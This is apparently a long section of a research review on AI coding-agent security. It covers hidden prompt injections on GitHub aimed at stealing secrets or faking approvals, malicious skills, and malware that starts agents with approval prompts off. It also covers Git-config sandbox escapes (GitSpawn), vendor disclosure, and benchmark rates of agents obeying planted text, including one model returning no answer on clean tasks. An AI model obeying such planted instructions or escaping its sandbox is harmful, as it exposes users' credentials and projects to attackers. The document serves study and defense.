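|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Pull requests by five agents and by people, December 2024 to July 2025 | 2.9% of the agents' and 4.6% of the people's contained a risky pattern |
| *SWE-chat* | Commits written almost entirely by agents and commits by people alone | The agents' commits introduced flaws at about 3.8 times the human rate |

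Kraishan's result is an average over products whose rates ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code. But Claude Code's typical pull request was also several times longer than the others, so it had more chances to contain a risky pattern. All the projects had more than 100 stars on GitHub, so their maintainers may have given agents small, well-defined tasks.

*SWE-chat* (2026) instead uses developers' recorded sessions with agents, in which the agent often wrote nearly all the code. That way of working is closer to vibe coding, which could explain some of the difference. Both studies rely on scanners, and neither randomly assigned the same work to agents and people.

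Controlled comparisons have not settled the question either. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) describes one experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and another in which the assistant did not harm security. In a study that gave people and models the same instructions, one person wrote all the human code. It is also becoming harder to arrange a control group that doesn't use AI. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), every participant did one task with GitHub Copilot and one without AI, but the researchers could not guarantee that people avoided AI when told to.

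The objection is therefore a good reason to reject claims that agents are generally worse than people. It matters less to someone deciding whether to publish an application. A professional team usually has someone who can recognize a missing permission check, but many vibe coders can't, and the agent seldom mentions it unless they ask.

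## Malicious content and attacks found in real use

The flaws and experiments described so far mostly show which attacks are possible. Evidence of what attackers have done comes from searches of public websites for malicious text and software, and from investigations of real attacks.

### Text that only agents see on GitHub

AI agents can read some text on GitHub that people don't see. An HTML comment, for example, stays in the raw text of an issue but doesn't appear on the page. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They collected all 95 million public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026, and about 48 million other items, including comments, from a public archive going back to August 2025.

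They first searched one month of data for phrases typical of prompt injection. Of the 123 candidates, 116 were false alarms, mostly ordinary English or people discussing and testing such attacks. They therefore extracted all hidden text, whatever its wording, and used two language models to select what seemed aimed at agents.

| Step | Items remaining |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142.7 million |
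| Contained hidden text, leaving out routine markers from automated tools | 4.9 million |
| Flagged by the first model | 34,448 |
| Kept by the second model | 13,141 |
| Not made up entirely of template text | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand as aimed at agents | 2,281 |
| Attacks | 43 |

The template check mattered because GitHub copies a project's template, including its hidden comments, into each new issue or pull request. Without the check, the researchers would have blamed contributors for text that the project had written. Checking by hand mattered even more, because the second model had labelled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks and only 32 of them were.

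Almost all the hidden text was therefore harmless, and attacks made up only 2% of the text aimed at agents. Two thirds of that text (1,519 items) came from projects coordinating their own agents, for example with a note claiming an issue so that other agents would leave it alone. Project insiders wrote 94% of these notes. Another 374 items influenced what an agent wrote, for instance by asking Copilot to review in Japanese. The remaining 345 restricted agents or asked them to identify themselves, often through a project's template.

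The coordination notes could become a security problem because anyone who can comment can imitate them. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes, in ten projects, that recorded an approval or a skipped check. They didn't test whether the agents verify a note's author, and they found no attack that copied a real note. The rate of coordination notes grew fivefold between June and September, while attacks showed no clear trend.

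#### What the attackers wanted

Nakibly and Babo counted text as an attack if it was meant to make someone else's agent act against the person or project it worked for. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were meant to steal secrets, much like Comment and Control, and eight to falsify an agent's decision, for example by claiming that an issue had already passed review. The other 16 were meant to use the agent for the attacker's benefit in other ways. In one, someone requested a feature for a small game bot and secretly asked the coding agent to award them a million points.

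Attacks were rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, but many were carefully targeted. Nineteen were aimed at projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the target agent's tools or output fields, which suggests the attacker had read the project's workflow. The total also includes 11 copies of one request, which a single account posted in its own repositories to make visiting agents promote its work.

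The researchers also searched the README files of the two million repositories with the most stars. Four contained attacks, but only two of the attacks were distinct, each appearing in two copies of a project. One project's lead developer had hidden an instruction for agents to buy a digital token. The researchers found no attacks in the READMEs of another 250,000 newly created repositories.

These counts are minimums because the search left out visible instructions, source code and agents' instruction files, and the archive held only a small part of GitHub's comments. On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, so an agent could still read them.

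#### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo gave each of the 43 attacks to five models, with a short description of the targeted agent's job. The models could request commands, file reads, labels and comments, but the mock tools only recorded these requests. The researchers repeated each case without the hidden text to confirm that the text caused a harmful action.

| Model | Followed the attack, fully or partly | Returned no answer |
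|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, complied in 8 of 43 cases (19%). It complied with none of the 11 copied requests, so its rate on the other 32 attacks was 25%. Seven of the eight successful attacks were against agents that sort issues. Owners have a good reason to choose a small model for that work, since the agent runs on every new issue.

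Four models resisted every attack, but Opus did so partly by returning no answer in about half the cases, which also left the legitimate task undone. In six cases, Opus returned no answer even after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

Each model gave only one response per attack, so the researchers judged longer attacks by their first step, and a second attempt might have gone differently. They also didn't use the projects' own harnesses or prompts. The results therefore can't serve as success rates for Claude Code, Codex or any other product in its default configuration. The study doesn't establish whether any of the attacks worked on their original targets.

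Removing HTML comments stopped every attack in the replay, but it would also remove the notes that projects write for their own agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only hidden text written by outsiders. They also advise limiting the secrets and write access given to agents that read issues.

### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

A skill is a folder with an instruction file in ordinary language and sometimes scripts or reference material. An agent loads it when it seems relevant to the user's request (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Codex later adopted it. In Claude Code, a skill's scripts can run with the user's full access rights unless the user has turned on isolation.

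In February 2026, researchers at the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills, mainly from ClawHub, a marketplace for the personal assistant OpenClaw. They used three automated detectors, which looked for deceptive instructions, malicious code and suspicious downloads. At least one detector flagged a critical problem in 534 of the skills, or 13.4% (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report*).

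The download detector contributed most to the total, flagging 10.9% of ClawHub's skills. A harmless skill from an unknown author could easily trigger it, because its warning signs include software published by unfamiliar GitHub users. The researchers confirmed by hand that 76 skills were malicious, and eight of these were still available when the study was published. They didn't have time to check every flagged skill, so the true number was probably higher, although they counted copies under different names separately.

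Snyk's researchers report that their critical detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. This is weak evidence of accuracy because the confirmed cases came from skills the detectors had already flagged, so the catch rate doesn't measure how many malicious skills they missed. Popular skills are also an easy test for false alarms. Snyk (2026) then announced the results under a headline about "1467 Malicious Payloads", but 1,467 was the number of skills with any security flaw, including careless handling of passwords.

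Estimates for ClawHub vary enormously with what researchers count.

| What counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Flagged by ClawHub's own scans, March 2026 | 46.8% |
| At least one critical problem in Snyk's scan, February 2026 | 13.4% |
| Confirmed as malicious by Snyk's researchers | 1.9% |
| Flagged by all three scanners in a later comparison, May 2026 | 0.69% |
| Rated malicious by ClawHub's automated review, May 2026 | 0.3% |

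The 46.8% figure comes from *Context Matters* by Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), who suspected that scanners were raising many false alarms. They checked whether the surrounding GitHub project explained the suspicious behavior in 2,887 flagged cases, and only 15 remained suspicious. That count may be too low, because an attacker can build a convincing project around a malicious skill. The check also required a GitHub project, whereas ClawHub hosts its skills itself.

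The last two rows come from *ClawHub Security Signals* by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, which compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. Of the skills that were flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. The scanners disagreed partly because they looked for different things. One checks files for known malware, while another assesses what the instructions would allow an agent to do. For example, a skill that deletes cloud servers may be dangerous even if it does what its author promised.

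People find these cases hard to judge too. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. They classed 80 as security tools that could be used for legitimate or malicious purposes and 27 as false alarms, but couldn't agree on the other 121.

Li and colleagues describe two attack campaigns that used skills. One in February 2026 involved at least 1,184 skills, and another in July reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted. The July campaign stole SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-publishing tokens from developers' machines and build servers. Snyk's researchers warn that attackers can inflate download counts, so the number of victims is uncertain. These attacks required users to install outside skills, so a new agent installation wasn't exposed by itself.

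### Documented attacks on developers

The table lists five attacks and the harm that investigators or the affected companies have reported.

| Attack | What the attackers compromised | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fake recruiters, since at least 2022 | Developers' machines, through malicious interview projects | Stolen credentials, files and cryptocurrency wallets; no victim count |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An official release of Amazon's coding extension | None, according to Amazon |
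| Nx, August 2025 | Official releases of a popular build tool | Stolen credentials and files in more than 1,000 public repositories |
| Packages with Claude Code hooks, May 2026 | Machines of developers who installed imitation packages | No victim count |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | The copy in Cursor's marketplace | Up to 5,000 developers exposed; no count of successful intrusions |

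#### Fake job interviews

In the fake-recruiter campaign, attackers pose as employers from cryptocurrency or AI companies and ask developers to work on a malicious project. Microsoft (2026) found that some victims ran a malicious package, while others opened the project in Visual Studio Code and marked it as trusted, which started a task that installed malware. The malware searched for passwords, signing keys and wallets, and could record keystrokes and take screenshots.

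Visual Studio Code's default trust prompt gave these developers a chance to stop the task, but they had been told to expect an ordinary interview exercise. In Cursor, where Oasis found the prompt off by default, the same kind of task could start without asking them. The attack doesn't need an AI agent, though developers who use one face much the same decision about whether to trust a project.

The malware can also spread through its victims' work. Trend Micro found that malicious editor settings are shared along with a project's code, and that attackers add malware to victims' other repositories. By late March 2026, Trend Micro had identified more than 750 infected repositories, according to VPNCentral's *Void Dokkaebi uses fake job interviews to spread malware through code repositories*. A developer could receive a malicious project from a colleague who didn't know it was infected.

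#### Malware that used coding agents

An attacker got malicious code into the Visual Studio Code extension for the Amazon Q assistant, and Amazon released the compromised extension to users. The code was meant to start the agent with approval prompts off and have it delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error prevented the code from running and that no customer systems were affected.

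The Nx attack did succeed. Attackers published malicious versions of the build tool on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. When a developer installed one, a script collected credentials and looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found any of them, it used them to search for more files to steal, again with approval prompts off. It then put the stolen data in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts.

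The agents' default permission modes offered little protection in either case, because the attacker's code was written to start its own session and set the mode.

#### Packages that planted start-up hooks

In May 2026, someone published imitations of well-known npm packages that contained malware and a Claude Code hook to start it. OSV's *MAL-2026-3648* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes three packages from one account. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* identifies five packages from two accounts, all containing the same malware, which looked for credentials in environment variables and the developer's home folder.

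The malware first ran during installation, before the developer had used the package or opened Claude Code. The hook was meant to run it again at the start of later sessions. Only this second step depended on Claude Code's defaults, which let a trusted project's hooks run without asking about each one. The hook may have worked less often than SafeDep suggests, because it arrived in the package's own folder, while Claude Code loads project settings from the folder the developer is working in.

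Other malware has placed hooks directly in developers' projects. Hive Security warns that these hooks remain after a developer removes the malicious package, so cleaning up also requires checking the project's settings. Pico's *323 npm Packages Compromised in 39 Minutes* describes a worm that installed Claude Code hooks in May 2026. The compromised packages normally had about 16 million downloads a week, but the number of people who installed an infected version is unknown.

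#### A tampered Claude Code extension

On October 29, 2026, Cursor's marketplace offered a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. The incident affected versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 on Windows and macOS, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). An Anthropic employee said the company's own distribution channels were unaffected.

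*Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the extension gathered information about the machine and tried to open a connection through which the attacker could return. Cursor later traced the incident to a stolen credential for another company, Fireworks AI. The theft led to further intrusions and access to the marketplace's files. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that up to 5,000 developers were exposed.

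Users who installed or updated the extension from Cursor's marketplace during those hours were exposed without changing any settings. As with Plugin4Shell, choosing a reputable product didn't protect them, because the marketplace delivered different code from what the extension's developer had published.

In all five cases, the attackers relied on ordinary malicious software or planned to use it to start an agent. Prompt injection attempts also occur outside GitHub. In October 2026, Forever Security described an instruction file in a Downloads folder that was meant to make Codex install a malicious package. Codex's default sandbox would normally require the user's approval for the download, but it is unclear whether the attempt succeeded or what settings the user had.

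### Attacks that go unseen

Many successful attacks probably never become public. Malware that copies a password may leave no visible damage, and a victim who later learns that someone else is using the password may not connect it with a project they opened weeks earlier. Security companies mainly see attacks on their own customers and in public software registries, so attacks through private repositories are much harder for outside researchers to find.

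Credential theft can be especially hard to trace when attackers use the stolen credentials elsewhere. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) describes two campaigns in which attackers used stolen developer credentials to take more secrets and compromise GitHub workflows. A coding agent, an infected package or an accidental leak could expose such credentials, and the later attack may look the same in each case.

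Identifying the people responsible is also difficult. Six of the 43 GitHub attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to check whether an attack worked. Nakibly and Babo still counted them as attacks because those services can receive real secrets. The 35 attacker accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack, which fits an established researcher as well as a criminal using an old or stolen account.

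Even a complete count of malicious text or packages wouldn't give a success rate, which would require knowing how many agents encountered each attack, which settings they used and what happened next. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports Google's view that these tools have significantly expanded software supply chain risks. The documented cases support that warning, but a rise in published incidents could be partly due to more researchers looking for them.

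## How flaws are reported and how vendors respond

A researcher who finds a flaw in a coding agent could publish it immediately, but attackers would then learn about it at the same time as users. Most researchers follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor privately and publish the details later, ideally once users can install a fix. The process usually has six steps:

1. The researcher sends the vendor a private report, directly or through a service such as HackerOne. It normally names the affected version and includes a demonstration.
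2. The vendor's security team tries to reproduce the problem and checks whether someone has already reported it. If so, the team closes the new report as a duplicate.
3. The team decides whether the problem is in scope, meaning that it breaks a protection the product is supposed to provide. Even a real, reproducible problem can fail this test.
4. The vendor writes a fix and releases it, often without mentioning the flaw.
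5. The vendor or another authorized organization gives the flaw a CVE number and publishes an advisory listing the affected versions.
6. The researcher publishes the details. Many researchers set a deadline in advance, commonly 90 days, so that a vendor can't keep a flaw secret by never fixing it.

The Zero Day Initiative pays researchers for flaws and passes them to vendors. It reported a flaw in Codex Desktop to OpenAI on June 2, 2026, according to its advisory, *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026). OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) shows that OpenAI published a CVE entry on September 1, and the initiative published its advisory on September 10.

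Codex Desktop's version numbers look like dates. If they are, the first fixed version dates from about May 19, so OpenAI had probably heard about the flaw from someone else first. People still using an older version would then have had no public warning for more than three months.

### GitSpawn

On September 1, 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published GitSpawn, the group of eight flaws in seven coding agents mentioned earlier. All eight involve Git commands that the agents run in the background. A repository's own Git settings can name a program for Git to run during these commands, and the agents had not turned that feature off. A malicious repository could therefore make Git run an attacker's program outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt.

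Git doesn't copy these settings when someone clones a repository. The Hacker News explains that the victim has to receive the project as a folder that still contains its .git directory, for example in a ZIP file or on a shared drive. A link to a malicious GitHub project wouldn't be enough, but a fake recruiter could easily send such a folder.

Default settings gave little protection to someone who had received such a folder. Opening the project or starting the agent in it was enough to trigger the flaw in Codex and in one of the two Claude Code cases. In the other Claude Code case and in goose, an open-source agent, the user also had to run a review command.

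The table combines The Hacker News's account with grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents*, which reproduces Manifold's record of the vendors' responses.

| | Reported in 2026 | Vendor's response | Status on September 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, startup check | June 26 | Duplicate of another report from that day | Fixed by version 2.1.196 |
| Qwen Code | July 7 | Accepted | Unpatched in 0.22.3 |
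| goose | July 13 | Acknowledged | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Grok Build | July 14 | Duplicate of an earlier report | Unpatched in 1.0.13 |
| Claude Code, review command | July 15 | Duplicate of an internal ticket | Unpatched in 2.1.252 |
| Hermes Agent | July 20 | None | Unpatched in 0.21.0 |
| Codex | Not stated | Published three CVE entries | Fixed in CLI version 0.131.0 |
| Cursor | Not stated | Not stated | Fixed; version not stated |

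Hermes Agent's developers merged a fix on September 2, but HOL's *CVE-2026-71963* notes that they had not yet included it in a numbered release. On October 30, Anthropic changed Claude Code's /ultrareview command to check that the user trusts the project before it runs Git. The release note says the terminal version, which Manifold had tested, already made this check. Anthropic doesn't mention GitSpawn, but the change appears to close the remaining Claude Code case. The makers of Qwen Code and Grok Build don't appear to have announced fixes.

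Manifold published 43 to 56 days after reporting the four unpatched flaws, well short of the common 90-day deadline. The vendors could reasonably object that this put their users at risk while they were still working on fixes. However, the method was no longer secret, since the researcher Justin Steven had described it in 2022 and goose's advisory, which OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026) dates to August 10, had identified the same Git feature. Publication also seems to have helped in at least one case. Hermes Agent's developers had not acted on the report for six weeks, then merged a fix the day after publication.

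### Fixing one route at a time

Anthropic had already fixed several flaws of this kind in Claude Code. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59041* (2025) describes one from September 2025, in which text from a repository's Git settings could run as a command before the user answered the trust prompt. In November, version 2.0.34 stopped running one Git command before the prompt. Sonar then found that version 2.0.50 still ran five others before the prompt, one of which could start an attacker's program through a different setting. Anthropic fixed this by mid-December, in version 2.0.71.

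Manifold found the original startup behavior again in version 2.1.193, released on June 25, 2026. It is unclear when or why it returned. Someone may have added a feature that needed information from Git at startup, without knowing why colleagues had removed the earlier check. Anthropic would probably catch such a mistake if it tested each release by opening a malicious repository.

Each fix dealt with the reported case, but Git has many settings that can make it run a program, and an agent may call Git from many places. According to HOL, Hermes Agent's developers took a broader approach, testing ten ways the agent's automatic Git calls could start a program, and their fix blocked all ten. Cohen (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 4*, reports a related problem in Cursor, whose sandbox protected the usual location of Git's settings but not every place Git can keep them.

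A change to Git itself could protect every agent at once, but according to grith, Git's developers consider these settings features and don't plan to change how Git treats them. Their position is reasonable, since programmers use the settings for legitimate purposes and Git can't determine who wrote them. Git has had an optional protection against a related attack since 2022, but grith found in tests that it doesn't help when the malicious project is an ordinary folder.

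Someone on the Git mailing list proposed that Git put a secret mark in every repository the user creates or clones, and refuse to run programs named by a repository without the mark. This would stop the GitSpawn attacks without requiring each agent's developers to find every dangerous setting. It would presumably inconvenience people who copy their own projects between computers, because each computer would have a different secret.

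Without a change to Git, researchers have to persuade each vendor separately. After Adversa AI found the TrustFall behavior in four products, it decided that reporting to individual vendors no longer made sense, because "you can responsibly disclose a vulnerability to a vendor, but not a convention". GitSpawn is some evidence against that view, since Rosales's separate reports led to several fixes. But the vendors finished their fixes at different times, and the first to publish an advisory gave attackers a strong hint about what to try on the others.

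### What vendors accept as a flaw

Vendors rarely treat a model following planted instructions as a flaw in itself, but they do accept reports in which those instructions lead to an action that the approval rules or the sandbox should have stopped.

The rules of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, made the same distinction. Contestants could attack Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, but only through a common use of the agent. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that the rules excluded attacks that manipulated the model without crossing a security boundary and attacks that needed a mode without permission checks. Contestants still demonstrated flaws in all three products.

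MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026) shows how OpenAI applies this distinction. Codex could follow instructions in a malicious repository and run a command that wrote to files without asking the user, because its safety check misread the command. OpenAI identified the faulty check as the flaw and corrected it in Codex CLI 0.131.0. According to the entry, the flaw didn't turn off the sandbox, which on macOS and Linux could still stop the command from writing outside permitted locations.

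This approach makes sense for vendors because they can fix a faulty check but can't promise that a model will never be misled. However, it doesn't cover attacks that use only actions the agent is allowed to take. The contest's rules also excluded the many people who turn off permission checks.

#### Actions after the trust prompt

Anthropic declined the TrustFall report because the user had already accepted the trust prompt, and Microsoft gave a similar reason for rejecting Forever Security's report about Visual Studio Code. But Anthropic did issue an advisory, recorded in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), because an earlier prompt didn't make clear that Claude Code could execute a project's files.

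That advisory makes it harder to argue that a misleading prompt is outside the threat model. Anthropic could reply that the current prompt does mention executing files.

#### A flaw that Cursor fixed but didn't accept

In July 2026, Rosales reported a separate flaw in Cursor's command-line agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* explains that it affected an optional feature that gives the agent its own copy of a project. When a user started the feature, a command from the repository ran before the trust prompt and outside the sandbox, even if the user had turned the sandbox on.

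Cursor moved the command behind the trust prompt three days after the report. Six days later, it closed the report as "informative", meaning it saw no security impact. It published no advisory. Manifold says the sandbox problem remains.

Cursor gave two reasons, the first being that the victim has to clone or open an attacker's repository. That affects how serious the flaw is, but a trust prompt exists for exactly this situation. Manifold also points out that Cursor had accepted an earlier flaw with the same precondition, and that flaw received a CVE number and a score of 8.8.

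Cursor's other reason was that the report didn't demonstrate a bypass of workspace trust. This is hard to reconcile with the fix, which made the command wait for the trust prompt. Cursor could fairly have rated the flaw less serious because users had to choose the feature, but people with an older version still needed to know about it.

#### When the behavior is intended

Anthropic also closed two reports about Claude Code as informative, according to Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability*. Anthropic compared the behavior to a Git feature that runs a program to supply a user's credentials, presumably because that feature is meant to run a program named in the settings. Phoenix accepts the comparison but replies that Git's feature has led to seven CVE entries since 2020, and that Git's developers added protections after each.

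Vendors have good reasons to define vulnerabilities narrowly. If they published an advisory for everything a malicious project can do once a user decides to run it, users would start ignoring advisories, and security teams would have less time for flaws they can fix. But when a vendor treats an unsafe default as intended behavior, it usually publishes neither a CVE entry nor an advisory. Users then depend on the researcher's publication, which many will never see.

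### CVE numbers and severity scores

MITRE runs the CVE catalogue but authorizes many other organizations, including software companies, to assign numbers. OpenAI assigned the numbers for the Codex flaws. For Hermes Agent, whose developers had not acted on the report, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71963* (2026) lists the security company VulnCheck as the assigner. Outside assigners are important because without them a vendor could keep its own flaws out of the catalogue. A flaw can therefore have a CVE number even if the vendor doesn't accept it, like the two that Phoenix describes.

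The CVSS score may come from another organization. OpenAI published CVE-2026-19591 without a score, and CISA added one of 8.8 the next day. Scores also appear in the National Vulnerability Database, run by the US standards agency NIST. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research* reports that the database listed a score of 7.5 for the Claude Code flaw that leaked API keys, while MITRE's copy of the entry listed 5.3.

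Only the goose flaw had a CVSS score when The Hacker News reported on GitSpawn. The table adds later scores for Hermes Agent, from VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2*, and for Codex, from three OpenCVE pages: *CVE-2026-19590* (2026), *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) and the one cited above. The goose and Hermes Agent scores use CVSS version 4, and the Codex scores use version 3.1.

| CVE entry | Product | Score | Attack route assumed | User action assumed |
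|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-72718 | goose | 7.0 | Local | Yes |
| CVE-2026-19590 | Codex Desktop | 7.3 | Local | Yes |
| CVE-2026-19592 | Codex CLI and Desktop | 7.3 | Local | Yes |
| CVE-2026-71963 | Hermes Agent | 8.6 | Network | Yes |
| CVE-2026-19593 | Codex Desktop | 9.8 | Network | No |

In all five cases, a malicious repository's Git settings could run a program with the user's privileges. The scores differ mainly because the scorers described the attack differently.

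For the Codex flaws, version 3.1 adds one number for the damage to another for how easy the attack is. The damage is 5.87 in each case, because an attacker could read, change or delete the user's files. The ease of attack is 8.22 multiplied by four factors:

- the attack route, which counts as 0.85 over a network and 0.55 if local
- the complexity of the attack, which counts as 0.77 if low
- the access the attacker needs beforehand, which counts as 0.85 for none and 0.62 for a basic account
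- the victim's involvement, which counts as 0.85 if the victim does nothing and 0.62 if the victim has to act

For CVE-2026-19592, the ease of attack is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.62, or about 1.34. Adding the damage score gives 7.21, which the scale rounds up to 7.3. For CVE-2026-19593, the ease of attack is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. Adding the damage score gives 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

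The severity score of 9.8, which HOL's *CVE-2026-19593* attributes to CISA, is almost certainly too high. It was calculated as if the attack required no action from the victim, but OpenAI's description and the Zero Day Initiative's advisory both state that the victim has to open the malicious project. Correcting only that factor would lower the score to 8.8. The score would be 7.3 under the assumptions used for the other two Codex flaws.

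A flaw with a high score can still be unlikely to be exploited. OpenCVE lists an estimated probability of exploitation below 1% for all three Codex flaws, including the one that scored 9.8.

#### Why CVE counts are a poor measure of safety

GitSpawn shows that ranking products by their number of CVE entries would be misleading. Codex has three entries for this kind of flaw, while grith lists none for Qwen Code or Grok Build. But OpenAI had fixed the flaws in Codex before Manifold published, while the other two products were still vulnerable.

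One cause can also lead to many CVE entries, as with IDEsaster, where a few attack chains accounted for many of the CVE numbers. A single Copilot entry, however, covers two ways of running an attacker's code. Unsafe defaults that vendors consider intended, such as those behind TrustFall and the Cursor editor's automatic tasks, may get no entry at all.

Pwn2Own's prizes also gave researchers a reason to study three coding agents and not their competitors. A vendor's record is more informative if it shows how quickly fixes reached users, whether the same kind of flaw came back, and whether the vendor notified people still using an affected version.

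### How to read a report of a flaw

The version number matters most, and a report that a flaw is fixed can go out of date. A late-2025 report that Anthropic had fixed Claude Code's startup check was misleading by June 2026. The newest release may also lack a fix that the developers have already written, as happened with Hermes Agent. Products with similar names need separate checks. For example, Codex CLI and Codex Desktop have different version numbers, and some Codex flaws affected only one of them.

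A reader should then check which settings the researcher used and what the victim had to do. The Cursor flaw that Rosales reported in July affected only people who started an optional feature. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55607* describes a Claude Code sandbox flaw that an attacker could reliably exploit only if the user cloned a malicious repository and ran the agent on it. Developers do this often, so the requirement offers less protection than it might seem to. GitSpawn is somewhat less worrying because it requires the victim to receive a project as a folder with Git's own records inside, which is less common.

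A report is much more credible when someone other than the researcher confirms it, whether through the vendor's fix, a CVE entry the vendor wrote, or another group's discovery of the same problem. OpenAI credited three unrelated groups for its Git flaws, according to The Hacker News, and several Pwn2Own contestants used flaws that the vendors already knew about. Duplicate reports are good evidence that a flaw is real and a warning that attackers could find it too.

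Many of these reports come from companies that sell protection. grith sells a tool that monitors the programs an agent starts, and its table of GitSpawn flaws lists every one as a flaw the tool would have caught. grith tested this with only one agent and argues that the result applies to the others because the tool works at the operating-system level, which is plausible but untested. In the test, the tool paused to ask a person whether the malicious program could read a private key, so part of the protection depended on that person's answer.

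grith's description of the vendors needs some care too. It writes that a report closed as a duplicate has been read, matched and "then not fixed", but its own table shows that Anthropic fixed one of the three duplicates. To judge how well Claude Code now defends itself, grith searched the program file for the relevant Git options. It found them in version 2.1.263, which suggests that Claude Code uses them but doesn't show that it does so on every call.

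OpenAI and goose's developers published their own descriptions of the flaws, so readers don't have to rely on grith's account. A reader can accept those descriptions and still want an independent test of grith's product before buying it.

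## How the results compare with studies of other AI agents

Planted text can also hijack agents that manage someone's email, fill in web forms or work across a company's office software. Most studies cover only one kind of agent, which makes it hard to tell whether coding agents are unusually easy to hijack. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, alongside OpenClaw and four other personal assistants, using a benchmark called RedClaw-Bench.

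### Personal assistants and coding agents in one test

RedClaw-Bench has 330 cases covering 25 kinds of task. Most are office chores, such as filing an expense claim or updating a calendar, but a few involve software development. Each agent works in a container with the files it needs and web pages that imitate email and other applications. After each run, a program checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attack succeeded, which can both happen in the same run.

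In 30 of the cases, an email, file or web page contains an ordinary prompt injection. These attacks succeeded against Codex, running GPT-5.4, in seven cases (23.3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 12% to 41%). They succeeded against Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, in five (16.7%, with an interval of about 7% to 34%). Codex finished 70.0% of the users' tasks and Claude Code 36.7%. These results are no basis for ranking the two products, because attack success differed by only two cases and the agents ran different models.

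Larger differences appeared when the agent's instruction file already contained the attacker's text. Each row below covers 30 cases.

| Agent | Model | Attack succeeded | User's task finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| OpenClaw | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% | 76.7% |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 63.3% | 76.7% |
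| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.3% | 36.7% |

Only agents that ran the same model can be compared fairly. With GPT-5.4, Codex did no better than OpenClaw. With Sonnet 4.5, the attack succeeded in 26 of 30 cases against OpenClaw and 4 of 30 against Claude Code. This difference is another sign that the harness matters, as Bagmar and Saraf found with poisoned setup instructions.

But Claude Code also finished less than half as many tasks as OpenClaw with the same model. It may have stopped work when it noticed the attack, which would be reasonable, or it may have struggled with the office tasks and got less far. Li and colleagues measured task completion only in runs that contained an attack, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

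The OpenClaw rates are probably too high to represent attacks in general. Li and colleagues generated candidate cases automatically and kept those in which the attack had worked on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only 46.1% of the candidates that started with a poisoned file, memory or skill passed. On the finished benchmark, these attacks succeeded 90.7% of the time with the same harness and model. Some rejected candidates were faulty, but others were presumably attacks that OpenClaw had resisted. The selection makes the coding agents look better by comparison, because the attacks used on them were not chosen for having worked on them.

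Li and colleagues write that every harness used its official default settings. It is unclear what happened when a coding agent asked for approval during these automated runs, so the rates may not apply when a developer is at the screen.

#### Planting the text in the first place

Other cases tested whether outside material could get an agent to write the attacker's rule into its own instruction file. This worked in 76.7% of cases on Codex, 43.3% on Claude Code and 56.7% to 86.7% on OpenClaw, depending on the model. Meged's attack on OpenAI's build pipeline relied on the same step.

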